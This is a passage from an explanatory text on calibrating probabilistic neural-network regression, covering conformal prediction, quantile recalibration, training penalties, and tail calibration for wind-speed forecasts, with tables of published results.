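That probability is an average over possible held-out sets. With nine readings, the true coverage of the corrected quantile varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for 1,000 readings. Extreme levels also need more data. A finite 95% quantile with this guarantee requires at least 19 readings.

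This is the argument behind conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn any model's errors on held-out data into intervals with guaranteed average coverage. Dheur and Ben Taieb prove that quantile recalibration is the same as applying distributional conformal prediction at every level to intervals with no lower limit. The only change recalibration needs is to divide the count of PIT values below each level by n + 1 instead of n.

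For the quantile network they used a related method, conformalized quantile regression. It subtracts the predicted 90% quantile from the target for each held-out example, picks the difference at the same rank as above, and adds it to every predicted 90% quantile. The correction is a fixed number of centimetres, so it is the same for short and long tables.

Dewolf (2021) also recommends conformal prediction as a general calibration step. The paper compared interval methods and found that their performance varied widely between datasets, and that conformal prediction could improve methods that did poorly without it.

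The likelihood depends on how the recalibration map from old to new probability levels is interpolated. A step function gives a predictive distribution with no density. In the 57-dataset study, linear interpolation raised the NLL considerably, while a smooth curve improved calibration without raising the NLL much.

### Penalties during training

The alternative is to add a calibration term to the loss:

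loss = NLL or CRPS + λ × (distance of the PIT values from uniform).

One version, quantile regularization, measures the distance by the entropy of the PIT values, which is highest when they are uniform. Another penalises the calibration error itself. Counting the PIT values below a level gives no useful gradient, because the count does not change when a value moves slightly. Dheur and Ben Taieb therefore replace each value's contribution of 0 or 1 with a steep S-shaped curve, so that a PIT value 0.01 above the level counts as 0.27 instead of 0.

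A larger λ improves calibration but worsens the other scores. The chosen λ had the lowest calibration error on validation data among those that raised the CRPS by no more than 10%.

Recalibration on held-out data gave significantly better calibration than the penalties for every base network. For the two mixtures, the penalties preserved CRPS performance better. For the quantile network, the conformal correction gave both better calibration and a better CRPS than the penalties. Combining a penalty with recalibration did not significantly improve calibration, and it raised the CRPS and the NLL.

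The CRPS comparison partly reflects a difference in training data, since the penalised networks could train on the examples that recalibration had to hold back. In a follow-up, *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024) trained a mixture without those examples and compared it with and without recalibration. Recalibration never worsened the NLL, sometimes improved it notably, and made no significant difference to the CRPS. Most of the harm from recalibration therefore seems to come from holding data back from training, which matters more on small datasets.

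Calibration penalties act on the training set, a weakness that more data would reduce but not remove. When Wessel and colleagues raised the weight of such a penalty in a simple wind-speed model, calibration improved on the training data but not on the test data.

### Recalibration inside the training loop

Ordinary recalibration comes after training, so the network never learns to work with the correction. The 2024 paper puts the two together. If f is the predicted density, F its cumulative distribution and φ the density of the PIT values, the recalibrated density at y is f(y) · φ(F(y)), and its NLL is

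−log f(y) − log φ(F(y)).

Training minimises this sum, estimating φ afresh from each batch:

```
for each batch (x, y):
    pit  = F(y | x)                  # one value per example
    phi  = smooth_density(pit)       # estimated from this batch
    loss = average of -log f(y | x) - log phi(pit)
    take one gradient step on loss
recalibrate once more on held-out data
```

The last step is necessary because a batch the network has just trained on carries no guarantee for new data.

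The second term has the opposite sign to the entropy penalty because it cancels errors that all inputs share. For example, if a network predicts half the correct standard deviation for every input, its expected NLL is 0.807 too high, as calculated earlier. Its PIT values pile up near 0 and 1, and with the right φ the second term averages −0.807, which cancels the excess exactly. The gradients therefore come from errors that differ between inputs, which no single map can repair.

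This training followed by recalibration gave a significantly lower NLL than either an uncorrected network or ordinary recalibration on 44 datasets, after excluding 13 whose targets take few distinct values. Calibration was about as good as with ordinary recalibration, and the CRPS did not differ significantly. The gain was largest when the network predicted a single Gaussian. With ten Gaussians per prediction, the improvement over the uncorrected network was no longer significant, as expected if the map mostly compensates for an inflexible output.

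Blocking the gradient through φ made the NLL worse, so the benefit comes from the network adapting to the correction. The density estimate compares every pair of examples in a batch of 512, which nearly doubled the time per batch for these small networks, but the extra work does not grow with network size. On the excluded datasets, the method tended to lower the NLL but raise the CRPS, through the same loophole as mixture networks on the wine data.

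### A spread for an existing point model

Sometimes there is no network to retrain. For example, a physics simulation may give a good single prediction but take too much computation to run many times. Camporeale and Carè train a small network to predict only the standard deviation around such a model's prediction, using the inputs and the model's past errors.

Their loss is

β · CRPS + (1 − β) · RS,

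where RS, the reliability score, is the integrated squared gap between the cumulative distribution of the standardised errors and that of a normal distribution. They set β so that the two terms have comparable sizes at their minima.

RS counters the tendency of the CRPS to make all standardised errors the same size. RS is not enough alone because it depends only on the overall distribution of the standardised errors. Many assignments of σ therefore minimise it, including some that give wide predictive distributions to the wrong inputs.

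The loss was tested on eight standard datasets, with a network trained with MSE as the point model. The table gives the median, over 50 runs, of the largest gap between nominal and observed frequency, in percentage points.

| Dataset | CRPS only | CRPS + reliability | CRPS + reliability, then recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 26.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Concrete | 22.6 | 11.5 | 14.4 |
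| Energy | 29.3 | 13.0 | 29.2 |
| Kin8nm | 15.9 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| Power plant | 12.5 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Protein | 13.1 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Wine | 16.0 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Yacht | 26.0 | 19.5 | 24.3 |

Adding the reliability term to the CRPS loss improved calibration on every dataset and never made the test CRPS worse. The two terms do conflict on the training errors, but on new data the reliability term seems to have limited overfitting.

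The last column is weak evidence against recalibration. The paper reports using the same training sets for all methods and mentions no separate data for fitting the recalibration map. If the map was fitted to training errors, it would tend to underestimate errors on new data, which would explain why recalibration made results worse on six datasets.

### Rare, large outcomes

A forecast can be calibrated overall but wrong about extremes, because extremes make up a small share of any test set. Tail calibration requires that the predicted chance of exceeding a chosen threshold match how often it is exceeded, and that the positions of those exceedances within the predicted tail be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For example, suppose the threshold is 12.5 m/s, and a forecast gives a 4% chance of wind above it and a 1% chance of wind above 14 m/s. A wind of 14 m/s has passed three quarters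 of the tail's probability, so its position is 0.75.

Wessel and colleagues forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 British weather stations, treating speeds above 12.5 m/s as the tail. About one in 40 readings in the training data exceeded this threshold. They trained the same network 100 times with the CRPS, changing only the random initial weights and the order of the data. The 100 networks had similar CRPS values and were all well calibrated overall. In the tail, some were reasonably calibrated and others severely miscalibrated, and a user could not have identified the miscalibrated ones from their CRPS or overall calibration.

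They then fine-tuned the networks with an extra term in the loss, either a direct penalty on tail miscalibration or a CRPS that counts only thresholds above 12.5 m/s. They did the same with 100 networks that output samples, and fitted a simple linear model with each loss from the start. The table shows the percentage improvement over plain CRPS training, with negative numbers where the result got worse.

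| Model | Added term | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Tail penalty | −4.77 | −187 | 65 |
| Linear model | Tail-weighted CRPS | −0.09 | −14 | 45 |
| Network, mean and spread | Tail penalty | −0.12 | −16 | 2 |
| Network, mean and spread | Tail-weighted CRPS | −0.11 | 10 | 49 |
| Network, samples | Tail penalty | −0.98 | −42 | 57 |
| Network, samples | Tail-weighted CRPS | −0.15 | 1 | 49 |

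The direct penalty made overall calibration worse in all three models. The linear model's 187% increase in overall error is large because that error was very small to begin with, and in absolute terms calibration improved more in the tail than it worsened elsewhere. The tail-weighted CRPS made overall calibration somewhat worse in the linear model but not in either kind of network. Both terms also made the 100 networks much more alike in the tail, which matters to someone who will train only one.

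*Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) presents a correction that needs no retraining, only two maps fitted on held-out data. The first corrects the predicted chance of exceeding the threshold. For example, if forecasts of 4% come true 6% of the time, the map changes 4% to 6%. The total probability below the threshold then falls from 96% to 94%, but the distribution there keeps its shape. The second map is quantile recalibration restricted to the tail, applied to the positions of the outcomes that exceeded the threshold.

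They tested it on eight UCI datasets, with the threshold at the 90% quantile of the training targets. The errors below are average gaps, in percentage points, for networks trained with the CRPS.

| Correction | Tail calibration error | Overall calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 | 4.8 |
| Quantile recalibration | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Tail method | 13.6 | 4.6 |

Ordinary recalibration hardly reduced tail error, because it applies one map to the whole distribution, and opposite errors in different forecasts cancel out when that map is fitted. Across all training losses, the tail method had lower tail error than ordinary recalibration in 80 of 120 comparisons, but lower overall error in only 46.

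Part of the 13.6-point error is due to chance. The yacht dataset has 308 rows, so its test set contains about three outcomes above the threshold, and even a perfect forecast would show a gap of around 18 points on those outcomes. The fit also suffers from too little data, since only five or six held-out yacht examples exceed the threshold. In Shahroudi and Kull's simulations, fitting the maps to so few cases could make calibration worse, and shrinking the correction towards no change removed much of the harm. The method also handles only one threshold, which the user has to choose in advance.

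### Right on average

None of these corrections makes the forecast right for each input. Camporeale and Carè cite an objection by Levi and colleagues that quantile recalibration does not distinguish informative uncertainty from uninformative uncertainty. If a network's predicted standard deviations were random numbers unrelated to its errors, it would still pass every coverage check after recalibration.

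Dheur works on a partial remedy in which a second model uses quantile regression to estimate how large the errors tend to be at each input. The conformal step then uses errors adjusted for this estimate. The better the second model, the more coverage improves for particular inputs, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

Average coverage also depends on the mix of inputs in the held-out data. In the earlier example of short and long tables, intervals of equal width covered 90% of all readings but only 80% of those from long tables. If a furniture maker recalibrates the network on an even mix and then uses it only for long tables, the 90% intervals will contain only 80% of the readings, even though the network and the measuring noise haven't changed.
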